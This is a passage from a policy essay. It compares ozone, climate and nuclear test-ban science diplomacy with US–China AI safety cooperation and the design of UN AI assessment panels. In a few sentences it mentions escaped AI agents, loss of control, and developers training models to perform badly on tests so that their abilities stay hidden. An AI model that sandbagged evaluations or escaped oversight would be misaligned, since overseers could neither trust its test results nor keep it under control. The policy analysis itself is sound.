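The IPCC, set up in 1988, made the basic science of climate change steadily more certain, but governments did not act on it as they had on ozone. Sunstein notes that between 1990 and 2004, US emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell almost to zero while US greenhouse gas emissions grew rapidly. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits for wealthy countries, and several governments that ratified it missed their targets. Under the Paris Agreement, countries have pledged smaller cuts than the agreement's own goals require.

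Sunstein's explanation is again cost. Prominent studies suggested that the United States would spend far more on Kyoto than it would gain, even if every country complied. He reports that officials of both political parties believed these studies, but he does not say the studies were right. He also observes that European governments, above all Britain's, had dismissed the ozone science as speculative when CFC controls threatened their industries, but were bolder on climate change, while the United States moved in the opposite direction. The quality of the evidence does not easily explain this reversal, which suggests that governments demand more proof when action would cost them more.

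Sunstein's critics think he relies too heavily on national totals. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that a country's overall costs and benefits don't reliably predict its policy, which is a fair point about a government with powerful lobbies. According to a summary of the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all and thought Sunstein had played down the differences between the two problems. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta cite a study in which only 11 of 24 countries behaved on climate as their costs and vulnerability predicted. Another study, based on interviews, found that political leaders in Germany, Japan and the Netherlands had pushed for cuts regardless of costs or scientific evidence. Costs explain a good deal about climate policy, but leaders' personal convictions can matter too.

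The threshold experiments suggest that the cuts were also weak because the point at which warming becomes catastrophic is uncertain. Scientists have become much surer that people are warming the planet, but not about where that point lies. Hurlstone and colleagues write, for example, that the great polar ice sheets might begin to collapse at any concentration of carbon dioxide between 350 and 550 parts per million. In 2009 governments attributed a 2°C limit to "the scientific view", but no such view existed, and a year later they were already discussing 1.5°C.

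By this reasoning, the IPCC could keep improving its account of warming indefinitely without changing states' incentives much. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists would have to reduce uncertainty about the threshold almost to zero, and that they never will. He may be too pessimistic, since his later experiment found some success when the threshold was known to lie within a narrow range, but the range for the ice sheets is wide.

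### Which of these conditions hold for AI

The American and German governments responded to evidence when it described serious harm to their own people or forests. AI assessors can provide similar evidence about cyberattacks by counting the software flaws a model finds and the attack steps it completes. An economist could use these counts to roughly estimate national losses. Nobody could yet make such an estimate for loss of control, because neither international assessment gives a probability of it happening.

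CFC users could also switch to another chemical and still have a working refrigerator. A government has no comparable substitute for a frontier model, and if it slows its own developers, it may lose money and fall behind a rival. Governments therefore have to give up more to restrain AI than they did to protect the ozone layer. Some smaller measures, such as incident warnings and comparisons of safety tests, require little sacrifice. Shared evidence is more likely to affect what the US and China do about these measures than how fast they let their companies build frontier models.

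The danger point is even less certain for AI than for climate. No assessment has identified the level of ability at which people would lose control of a system. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree that such a point exists and still race towards it, as the students did when they knew only that the danger point lay between 100 and 200 chips.

AI also differs from the game. In the game, every country's effort adds to a common total, so one country can make up for another that does too little. With AI, a single laboratory might cross a danger point by itself, and nobody else's caution would make up for it. On the other hand, two governments oversee most of the companies that could do this, and two governments can watch each other more easily than nearly two hundred can.

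The ozone treaty had trade restrictions to deter countries from staying out. The US–China agreement has nothing similar. The US controls exports of advanced chips, but it already uses those controls to protect its lead, so China would have little reason to believe the US would lift them in return for safer behaviour.

The history of the ozone technology panel is more encouraging, but it suggests that governments should set a modest requirement before the expert assessment, whereas supporters of a shared assessment want the assessment first. AI companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, as CFC companies did. A panel that asked them today how much safety they could afford might get answers like those of 1979. If governments first required companies to report every escaped agent within a day, for example, the companies would need to work out how to detect escapes, and their engineers would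 have a reason to compare methods. An expert panel could then advise governments on how much further to go.

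## What scientific experts did in the nuclear test ban talks

A government that misjudged the science in the nuclear test ban talks risked letting an enemy develop better weapons in secret, whereas in the ozone and acid rain talks it risked dying forests or money wasted on needless pollution cuts. American and Soviet scientists twice tried to work out how governments could detect a hidden nuclear explosion. Their first attempt, in 1958, produced an agreed report, but the agreement collapsed within a year and a half. The second began in 1976, included scientists from many other countries, and led to the monitoring network of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests.

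### The Geneva Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, fallout from open-air nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. The United States would not sign a ban without a system to verify it, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists study how to detect violations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political matter, but agreed to the study in May.

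The two leaders never agreed on the purpose of the meeting. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets took this to mean that the meeting was a formality before a treaty that was bound to follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was possible.

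The conference ran in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Experts from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met with experts from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The three American delegates disagreed about a ban, as Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Ernest Lawrence opposed it, Robert Bacher moderately favoured it, and the chairman, James Fisk, was considered neutral. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet team, which also included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The State Department sent only three junior observers.

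In May the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that the delegation "could not be freed from considerable political guidance", according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. In June he told reporters that he did not expect the scientists to need political guidance. He tried to keep them from deciding how good a detection system had to be, which was a political question. He thought that even a 50–75% chance of detection might deter Moscow from cheating, and he wanted politicians to choose from several options. But the experts recommended a single system and called it "workable and effective", which was partly a judgment about how much risk was acceptable.

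The Soviet delegates had instructions too. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville, a CIA official, says they spent the first two days trying to get the West to promise that tests would stop if the conference succeeded. They asked for a day's delay, apparently to consult Moscow, and then dropped the demand. Later, for several weeks, they held up a proposal to collect radioactive debris by aircraft because they feared the flights would be used for spying. They finally accepted flights by a country's own aircraft with foreign observers on board.

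Evidence sometimes changed the Soviets' position. They had used theory to calculate how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical range was much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western conclusion with minor changes.

### The control system and its limits

The experts agreed that explosions in the air and the oceans would be fairly easy to detect. A deep underground explosion might be detectable only through seismic waves, vibrations that earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from just one contained underground nuclear test, an American explosion called Rainier in September 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT, compared with about 15 kilotons for the Hiroshima bomb.

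Detecting a tremor was easier than showing what had caused it. An explosion pushes rock outwards, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The Western experts wanted at least five stations to record this "first motion" clearly.

The Americans calculated that a network able to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton would need about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British experts, suggested raising the limit to five kilotons, which would require 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The conference adopted his plan, which would put 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with 30 or more staff. The five-kiloton limit was therefore partly a compromise over how many foreign observers the Soviets would accept.

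Even this network would leave 20 to 100 events a year that might be explosions of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, and they might find it very hard to locate a deep explosion. The experts did not settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every suspicious event to trigger an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

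In letters included in the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la conférence d'experts* (1958), both governments asked the UN to circulate the findings. Treaty negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October.

### New test data and a dispute along national lines

That same month, the United States carried out more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier data had led scientists to expect, and the first motion was harder to read. American seismologists concluded that the experts' statements about five-kiloton events applied instead to events of about 20 kilotons. In late December, officials decided to show Soviet diplomats the data before the American press could publish it, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

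This courtesy did not help much. For months the Soviets refused to consider the data, arguing that the Americans had not used the type of seismograph specified in the 1958 report. *Note From Smith to Gray*, a set of White House papers from January 1959, includes a letter from a senior diplomat, Christian Herter, who wrote that the Soviets were "very suspicious of our motives". Moscow had accepted observers on flights, foreign staff on its soil and the principle of inspection to get the 1958 report, which the Americans now wanted to reopen.

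American agencies drew different conclusions from the same data. The State Department wanted to invite the Soviets to carry out joint explosions to learn more. The Defense Department would accept a ban only on underground tests above about 20 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons and had opposed a ban, wanted a treaty limited to tests in the atmosphere. Its chairman, John McCone, claimed in *Letter From McCone to John Foster Dulles* that American scientists completely agreed that the 1958 system was inadequate, but acknowledged that they disagreed about whether it could be improved enough.

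Soviet, American and British scientists finally discussed the data in November and December 1959. Much of the argument concerned seismic magnitude, a scale on which each whole number means waves ten times as large. For an explosion of *Y* kilotons, the two sides fitted different formulas to the American measurements:

American: M = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

| Yield | Magnitude by the American formula | Magnitude by the Soviet formula | How much larger the waves are by the Soviet formula |
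|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.5 times |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 2.1 times |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 1.3 times |

The formulas nearly agree for large explosions and differ most for small ones, which are the easiest to hide. Small earthquakes are also far more common than large ones. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviets eventually put it at 3,000.

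The two sides also disagreed about which measurements to count. A layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion. Soviet seismologists wanted to leave out readings from this "shadow zone" because those readings made explosions look smaller than they were. The Americans insisted on using all the data, and one of their mathematicians accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers.

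Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments or that the American scientists had orders to disagree. The data were limited enough that honest people could interpret them differently, and each side trusted the interpretation that suited its government.

Differences in rock explain part of the disagreement. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists later found that a given explosion produces much larger waves in the hard rock of the main Soviet test site than in the softer rock of Nevada. By later formulas, a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 3.9 in Nevada and 4.45 at the Soviet site. If earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, roughly 9,000 a year match the Nevada explosion and 2,700 match the Soviet one. The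 original estimate of 10,000 was therefore about right for Nevada, as was the final Soviet figure for the Soviet Union.

The Soviets had offered a clue to this difference in 1960, when they reported that 660 tons of ordinary explosive in Kirgizia had produced waves as strong as a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, refused to accept the claim without confirming details. Richards and Zavales consider the Soviet claim about right.

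### Muffling an explosion in a large cavity

Latter had already given the negotiators a bigger problem. At the suggestion of Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, he and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had worked out how to hide an explosion. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. In a large enough cavity, the explosion puts so little pressure on the walls that they spring back, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that they could be up to 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton explosion.

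Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, helped present the theory to the Soviets in 1959. His involvement is good evidence that the American scientists were not simply arguing for the policies they preferred. The Soviets took the theory as an accusation, and Bethe later said they seemed stunned by its implication that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent it from ending. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviets eventually accepted the theory but doubted that it would work in practice, whereas Barth writes that they rejected it as speculation.

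It was reasonable to doubt that hiding a nuclear test in a cavity was practical. An American panel estimated that a cavity would probably reduce an explosion's apparent size tenfold. Small chemical explosions in 1960 supported the theory, but the reduction was less than 300-fold. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a 0.1-kiloton nuclear explosion. By 1965 it had spent more than the planned $3.2 million without starting construction, even though it did not have to keep the work secret. But negotiators in 1959 could not know this, and the theory alone was enough to undermine confidence in the control system.

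### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The negotiators tried to work around the uncertainty. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted that threshold in March, along with joint research, but also wanted a halt to smaller tests. That June, Tsarapkin suddenly announced that the Soviet Union would carry out no underground explosions for the research. According to the newspaper report *Atom Ban Talks*, Western sources suspected that Moscow wanted to take the matter away from experts who might "reach too much agreement". This was Western speculation, but Soviet diplomats did have to retract positions their scientists had taken.

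American officials had also lost faith in expert meetings. When new data arrived in 1962, President John F. Kennedy's administration sent scientists to brief delegates informally in Geneva instead of asking for another technical working group. Eight countries allied with neither side had joined the talks there. The scientists won over many of the delegates but not the Soviets.

The new data were mostly encouraging. Seismologists cut their estimate of Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. The United States reduced its demand for inspections in the Soviet Union from 20 a year to between eight and ten, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Better evidence had narrowed the gap, but it could not settle how many foreign inspectors either leader should accept.

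In July 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the others' territory, so the treaty had no inspection system. In December 1958 American officials had discussed a ban on atmospheric tests alone as a fallback, and had noted that it would calm fears of fallout but probably do little to slow weapons development. In the three decades after the treaty, several countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

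Richards and Zavales argue that the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a full ban, and that American advisers had been far too pessimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, had told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero. They had learned to tell the two apart because earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions do. The main research on this method appeared too late for the 1963 negotiators.

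Better science might not have been enough to secure a full test ban. Officials who wanted to keep testing could cite scientific uncertainty, but they had other reasons too. The American military chiefs supported the 1963 treaty on condition that the United States continued an extensive programme of underground tests. Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a full ban.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

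Sweden, which belonged to neither military alliance, found a way for scientists to continue their work with no treaty in prospect. In 1976, at its suggestion, the international disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists. The Group's first mandate was much narrower than the question of whether a test ban could work. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, it covered the exchange of data between stations and data centres, and the equipment, procedures and money this would require.

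The Group met in Geneva once or twice a year until 1996. It had long mandates and chose its own leaders. Research institutes in many countries did much of the work between meetings. The Group tested its ideas in three worldwide trials.

In 1984 participants exchanged basic measurements, such as the time a seismic wave reached a station. According to the Conference on Disarmament, they sent the data over the network that weather services use to share observations, which nobody had used regularly for such a trial before. Every country's seismologists already had such measurements from earthquakes, so they could practise without revealing anything about weapons.

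Scientists in other countries could not check the basic measurements against the original recordings, which was a major limitation. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the full recordings too, and the second trial, in 1991, included them. If the scientists of 1959 had exchanged full recordings, each side could have examined the other's instead of arguing mainly over American ones.

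The third trial began full-scale operation in January 1995 and came close to a working system, rapidly collecting and analysing data from around the world. By then governments were negotiating a comprehensive treaty, and they based its seismic network on the Group's design. The network has 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send data on request. The treaty adds similar networks that detect sound in the air and the oceans and radioactive material in the air. An international centre distributes the data, and each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

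Multilateral negotiations on the treaty did not begin until January 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the Group does not deserve credit for it. Its work did give governments a tested design to use once they decided to negotiate, and they agreed on a text in under three years. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

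### American scientists at the Soviet test site

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. Official negotiators had failed to arrange such monitoring since 1958. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that American university scientists had the first station in place near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan by 9 July.

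The project was private only on the American side. On the day the first station opened, the Soviet leadership formally endorsed the agreement in its decision *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986) and told its foreign ministry to inform the Americans. President Ronald Reagan's administration refused to stop testing, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. The NRDC wanted to prove this wrong, and its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the project's purpose as demonstrating that verification was "not an obstacle" to a ban.

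Sceptics could therefore say the organisers had chosen their conclusion in advance. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives other than science, but that he could still do valuable experiments. He had a good point, because a recording can be useful whatever the host's motives. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions near the stations to test how well the instruments detected them.

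*The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018) credits the project with getting stalled official talks moving and with showing that American charges of Soviet cheating on an earlier limit were mistaken. Amramina and Pilipenko work at Russian geophysical institutes, one of which took part, so they have some reason to be generous. The Los Angeles Times, in *It's Encouraging*, noted more cautiously that Soviet approval of the project came shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. The Soviet leadership was becoming more open about monitoring in several forums, which could explain both the approval and the agreement. The project's clearest result was to show that foreign scientists could work beside a secret weapons site without either government first signing a treaty.

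### Why the second attempt lasted longer

The Conference of Experts and the Group of Scientific Experts studied much the same physics under very different conditions:

| | Conference of Experts | Group of Scientific Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Whether governments could detect violations of a ban | How countries could exchange and analyse seismic data |
| Duration | Seven weeks in 1958 | Twenty years, 1976–1996 |
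| Shared measurement | One underground nuclear test, recorded by the United States | Three trials using data from many countries |
| Revision | No agreed procedure | New designs tested in successive trials |

The lack of a procedure for revising the 1958 report did the most damage to the talks. The experts had data from only one explosion, so new tests were almost certain to change their conclusions. But Moscow regarded the report as a settled basis for a treaty, and Fedorov defended its wording as if it were binding. If the report had stated when and how experts would review it, the Hardtack data would have looked less like a trick to Moscow.

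Shared measurement helped because scientists argued about how to improve a system they were all using. The narrow mandate also helped, because a seismologist could report that a data link had failed without weakening his government's position on a ban. The drawback was that the Group avoided the questions that divided governments, such as inspections, which is partly why it could work peacefully for so long.

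The difference in duration is harder to interpret. Twenty years gave the Group time to correct its mistakes, but the Cold War also ended in that time. A similar group set up in 1958 might well have broken up in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The United States and China today are in some ways like the United States and the Soviet Union in 1958. Each suspects that the other will use safety talks to gain an advantage, and experts have little data on the most serious danger. The two governments may also mistake a scientific finding for a negotiated agreement. Suppose American and Chinese scientists agree that a certain test score marks a dangerous model. If a new kind of model makes the test useless six months later, whichever government wants to change the score will look as if it is backing out of a deal.

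The comparison between nuclear testing and AI fails on the most important technical point, which is whether one country can monitor another without its cooperation. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and other countries can record the waves thousands of kilometres away. A model that has learned to design a weapon or break into a network may give no outward sign of it. Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate its electricity use, but neither method shows what the models inside can do. To find out, outside experts have to test the model itself, and they need the owner's permission to do so.

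Concealment would also be much easier under an AI agreement than under a test ban. American planners in 1959 worried that a country could cheat by muffling a nuclear test, but this required digging an enormous hole in secret and turned out to be very difficult. A developer can hide a model's abilities by keeping the model on its own computers or by training it to do badly on tests.

Seismologists also studied geology that stayed the same, so a measurement of how waves travel under Kazakhstan was still useful twenty years later. By contrast, the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 went out of date within months, so AI scientists could not spend twenty years perfecting a network before governments used it.

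AI incidents resemble nuclear explosions more than AI abilities do, because outsiders can have their own evidence of them, as the victim of a break-in does in its records. Kyle Chan's suggestion that the two governments begin by sharing a few incidents already in the news resembles the Group's 1984 trial, in which scientists practised on data that revealed no secrets. Scientists could also practise by running joint tests on openly available models, since neither side would have to ask the other for access. None of this would reveal what a company's unreleased model can do, and there is still no equivalent of a seismograph for detecting that from outside.

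## Who should control the text of an assessment?

The Soviet government treated the scientists' 1958 report on nuclear tests as a settled bargain, which made the report very hard to correct. Asking governments to agree to a finding gives them a reason to stand by it, but also a reason to haggle over its wording first. UN scientific bodies give governments different degrees of control over the text. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, but can only comment on the radiation committee's drafts. The experts on the UN Panel on AI can publish without any government's consent.

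### How governments take part in three UN assessments

An IPCC climate assessment usually takes five to seven years. Experts propose a chapter outline, which governments approve. Authors then review published research. More than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries worked on the assessment completed in 2014. Outside experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the third. Some of the authors also draft a short summary for policymakers.

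Delegates then meet for several days to go through the summary line by line. All 195 member states may take part. The authors attend and explain whether a proposed change still fits the evidence. If one government objects to a sentence, the others have to persuade it, find different words or drop the sentence. Governments only "accept" the full report, which the IPCC (2018) defines as agreeing, without discussing each line, that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced. Governments also control these procedures, which they adopted in 1999 and had amended at seven later meetings by October 2013, according to the IPCC (2013).

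The UN's biodiversity panel, IPBES, copied much of this structure but loosened the rules. Governments help decide what an assessment should cover, and IPBES sets up temporary working groups for that subject. The authors may use government and charity reports that haven't been peer-reviewed, as well as the knowledge of indigenous and local communities. Governments approve the summary, but usually in less detail than at the IPCC. An assessment takes about three years, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. But Pouget and colleagues write that the looser rules made the work less consistent and less relevant to policy. They add that a 2019 review urged IPBES to do more to feed its findings into policy, which suggests that government approval doesn't guarantee that governments will use a report.

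The UN radiation committee, UNSCEAR, gives governments the least control over the text. Its scientists come from 31 countries chosen by the UN General Assembly. Governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the result. The committee reports directly to the General Assembly, which does not edit the report but lends it authority by passing a resolution acknowledging the work. Governments still compete for influence over the committee through its membership. In 1955 India and the Soviet Union wanted more neutral and communist countries on it, and had to compromise with the United States.

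### What governments deleted in Berlin in 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments spent six days in Berlin approving the IPCC's summary about cutting emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes the session almost sentence by sentence and is the clearest record of how approval changes a text.

The authors had sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and charted each group's emissions. They argued that income explained emissions better than any other indicator they had assessed, and that researchers used it widely. They also warned that other groupings would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low. Several developing countries objected that income ignored the emissions rich countries had already put into the atmosphere. They also expected diplomats to use the charts in negotiations on a new climate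 agreement, due in Paris the following year. Some of these countries were in the high- and middle-income groups and feared that the charts would shift the burden of cutting emissions onto them.

One of their complaints was technical and had some merit. The authors had grouped countries by income at a single date. Suppose two poor countries each emit 100 units in 1990. By 2010 one has become much richer and emits 300, while the other is still poor and emits 110. If the authors group them by income in 2010, the chart shows emissions tripling in the richer group and rising by only 10% in the poor one. If they use income in 1990, both countries count as poor, and the chart shows that group's emissions more than doubling, from 200 to 410. Both charts are accurate, but they would help different sides in a negotiation.

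A smaller group of delegates argued about the charts for three days. The authors offered to keep four similar groups and mention income only in a footnote on method, but several countries still refused. On Friday evening the delegates agreed to delete the charts, including one that grouped countries by region. Many of them disliked the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries", so they could not agree on replacement text and cut most of the related text too. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others then objected even to references to the material in the full report, and the delegates removed two of those.

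The losses included a chart comparing the emissions produced inside each group of countries with the emissions caused by what its people consumed. The chart might have helped some of the objectors, since it could have shown how much of poorer countries' emissions came from making goods for richer ones.

The deleted material survived in the full report and a longer technical summary because governments had authority only over the summary for policymakers, as the magazine Third World Resurgence explained. Twelve countries therefore registered reservations about those documents. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) lists them as Bolivia, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Iraq, Egypt, Venezuela, Malaysia, the Maldives, the Bahamas, India, Syria and Jordan. Several export oil, but the Maldives and the Bahamas are low-lying islands with strong reasons to want emissions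 cut, so the dispute was not simply between polluters and everyone else. It continued at a later session, where a delegate asked that anyone presenting the relevant parts of the technical summary mention the reservations, according to IPCC records.

### What survived

Delegates did not weaken everything they argued about:

| Subject | Dispute | Approved summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels' share of the growth in emissions, 80% from 2000 to 2010 in the draft | Saudi Arabia wanted a longer period and no mention of fossil fuels | About 78% from 1970 to 2010, including industrial processes, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
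| Cuts of 40–70% by 2050 in scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C | Several developing countries called the figures prescriptive | Kept, with figures for less strict scenarios added |
| Emissions from energy supply in the same scenarios | Saint Lucia asked for an addition | New text on cuts of 90% or more between 2040 and 2070 |
| Emissions by income group | Several developing countries rejected the categories | Deleted |
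| Ten countries' share of carbon dioxide emissions, about 70% | Germany wanted to restore the sentence from an earlier draft | Left out for lack of agreement |

The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had to intervene over fossil fuels, telling delegates that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility". Belgium's delegate reminded them that they were writing a summary "for, not by, policymakers". Wealthy countries bargained over wording too. Austria and Germany wanted to delete a statement that nuclear power could contribute more to low-carbon energy, while the United States and Canada wanted to keep it. The final text kept the statement but added that "a variety of barriers and risks exist".

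In these cases delegates kept figures about the world as a whole and dropped those that showed which countries were responsible. AI assessments could lose the same kind of findings. The UN Panel's first report compared the American and Chinese shares of AI computing power. Under the IPCC's rules, either government could have had that comparison removed. Findings about whose models are easiest to misuse would be even harder to get approved, although they are among the facts that American and Chinese negotiators most need.

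### How participants and later writers judged the process

Earth Negotiations Bulletin called endorsement by every country one of the summary's great strengths, but said that "casualties of the process are inevitable". It considered the finding about income the clearest casualty in Berlin. A similar dispute occurred in 1995, when some authors disowned a summary after changes to a passage on how economists value human life in different countries. The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary* reports that Shreekant Gupta, a coordinating lead author in 2014, publicly criticised what had been left out.

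A minister who reads only the summary won't see a chart that delegates cut from it, even if the full report still contains the chart. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the summary is the most visible part of a 16-chapter document. *The Politics of Approval* (2024), a scholarly study of the IPCC, reports that the summary's sentences and figures end up in ministers' speeches, news coverage and negotiations.

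Government approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. Governments approved the summaries of the IPCC's 2007 assessment, but critics later found mistakes in the assessment. An independent review in 2010 recommended reforms, and governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the next year, 23 years after founding the IPCC.

### Does approval commit governments to the findings?

Supporters of approval argue that these losses are worth accepting because governments take more notice of findings they have agreed to. Pouget and colleagues write that political support helps governments put the IPCC's findings directly into national and international policy. A delegate who approved the figure of 78% in Berlin would have looked foolish disputing it in Paris twenty months later. The discussion may also help, since delegates had to hear the authors explain the evidence and respond in front of other governments.

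But the commitment is weak. The United States joined the consensus at the Berlin session. It has since left the Paris Agreement, and the countries that stayed have not pledged enough to meet the agreement's goals.

Assessments can also influence governments that have not approved them. In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change that the British government had commissioned. Other governments had not approved any of it, but Pouget and colleagues note that it was widely acknowledged and that the UN drew on it. So the stronger argument for approval is that it makes a finding harder for governments to deny, since it does much less to make them act on it.

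### The Carnegie–Oxford plan for two linked reports

Pouget and colleagues concluded in 2024 that no single body could produce an AI assessment that was fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They recommended two reports with different owners.

Governments would control the slower of the two reports. The UN would produce it over several years, with diplomats and scientists writing it together, much as they do at the IPCC. It would cover benefits as well as risks, because many countries care more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. Independent academics would control the other report, which would appear at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would not edit the answers, so the academics could include forecasts that governments would otherwise be tempted to adjust.

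The two bodies would stay in contact without waiting for each other. The UN might sign a memorandum requesting the yearly report as a source for its own report, and the two bodies might exchange observers or share advisers. The UN would also have to use other sources, or some governments would feel that outsiders had written their report.

This arrangement would have helped in a dispute like the one in Berlin. If diplomats struck out a finding about open models, for example, it would still appear in the scientists' report, which would have its own summary and readers. The diplomats would therefore have less to gain by striking it out.

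Pouget and colleagues advised against letting the UN run both reports. They doubted that it could match the technical staff of Britain's AI safety institute, and they feared that political pressure on one report would spread to the other. They rated three other possible hosts for the scientists' report:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political and commercial disputes | Global membership |
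|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes knew frontier models best, but most countries had no institute. The OECD had long produced yearly expert reports, but China was unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council was less politically contentious, but it often raised money project by project and might have struggled to get companies to cooperate.

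The ratings were tentative, and one now looks wrong. The institutes got a "strong" for resistance to disputes because they were few, friendly and mainly technical. A year later, the American commerce secretary was using the American institute's tests to warn against Chinese models. China is unlikely to accept a report hosted by a network that includes that institute. On these ratings, the International Science Council now looks like the best of the three, provided that someone gives it a secure budget.

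### A proposal to let governments dissent in footnotes

While diplomats were negotiating the UN Panel's design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise. Experts would write the report, and a council of 40 governments would review it. Any government on the council could add a footnote saying it disagreed, but changing the experts' words would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes.

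Under this rule, the twelve countries that registered reservations in 2014 could have added footnotes, and the income charts would probably have stayed. Readers would have seen the finding and who disputed it, which is more informative than leaving the charts out.

The rule would not always protect the experts. The developing countries' negotiating bloc has 134 states, or 69% of the UN's members. With the same share of the council, it would have about 28 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite a sentence. Its members rarely all agree, though, and in Berlin, Saint Lucia and Madagascar were among the countries that regretted the deletions. A more serious weakness is that two-thirds of the council would also have to approve the whole report. Fourteen governments could refuse until the experts changed something, which would bring back much of the bargaining that the footnotes were meant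 to avoid.

### What governments built instead

Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in AI negotiations at the UN, recalls that those countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the administration of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and more say in nominating its experts. Wealthier countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The diplomats could not agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague resolution. The *FAQ* on the Panel states that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

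The world therefore has two AI assessments, and experts control both. The International AI Safety Report is close to the yearly report that Pouget and colleagues wanted, but it still depends on Britain and has no permanent international home. Nobody produces the slower report that governments would control. The Global Dialogue lets governments discuss the UN Panel's findings but does not require them to agree on those findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned against this kind of UN panel because they thought a scientist-led UN report might dilute the treatment of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement can bring.

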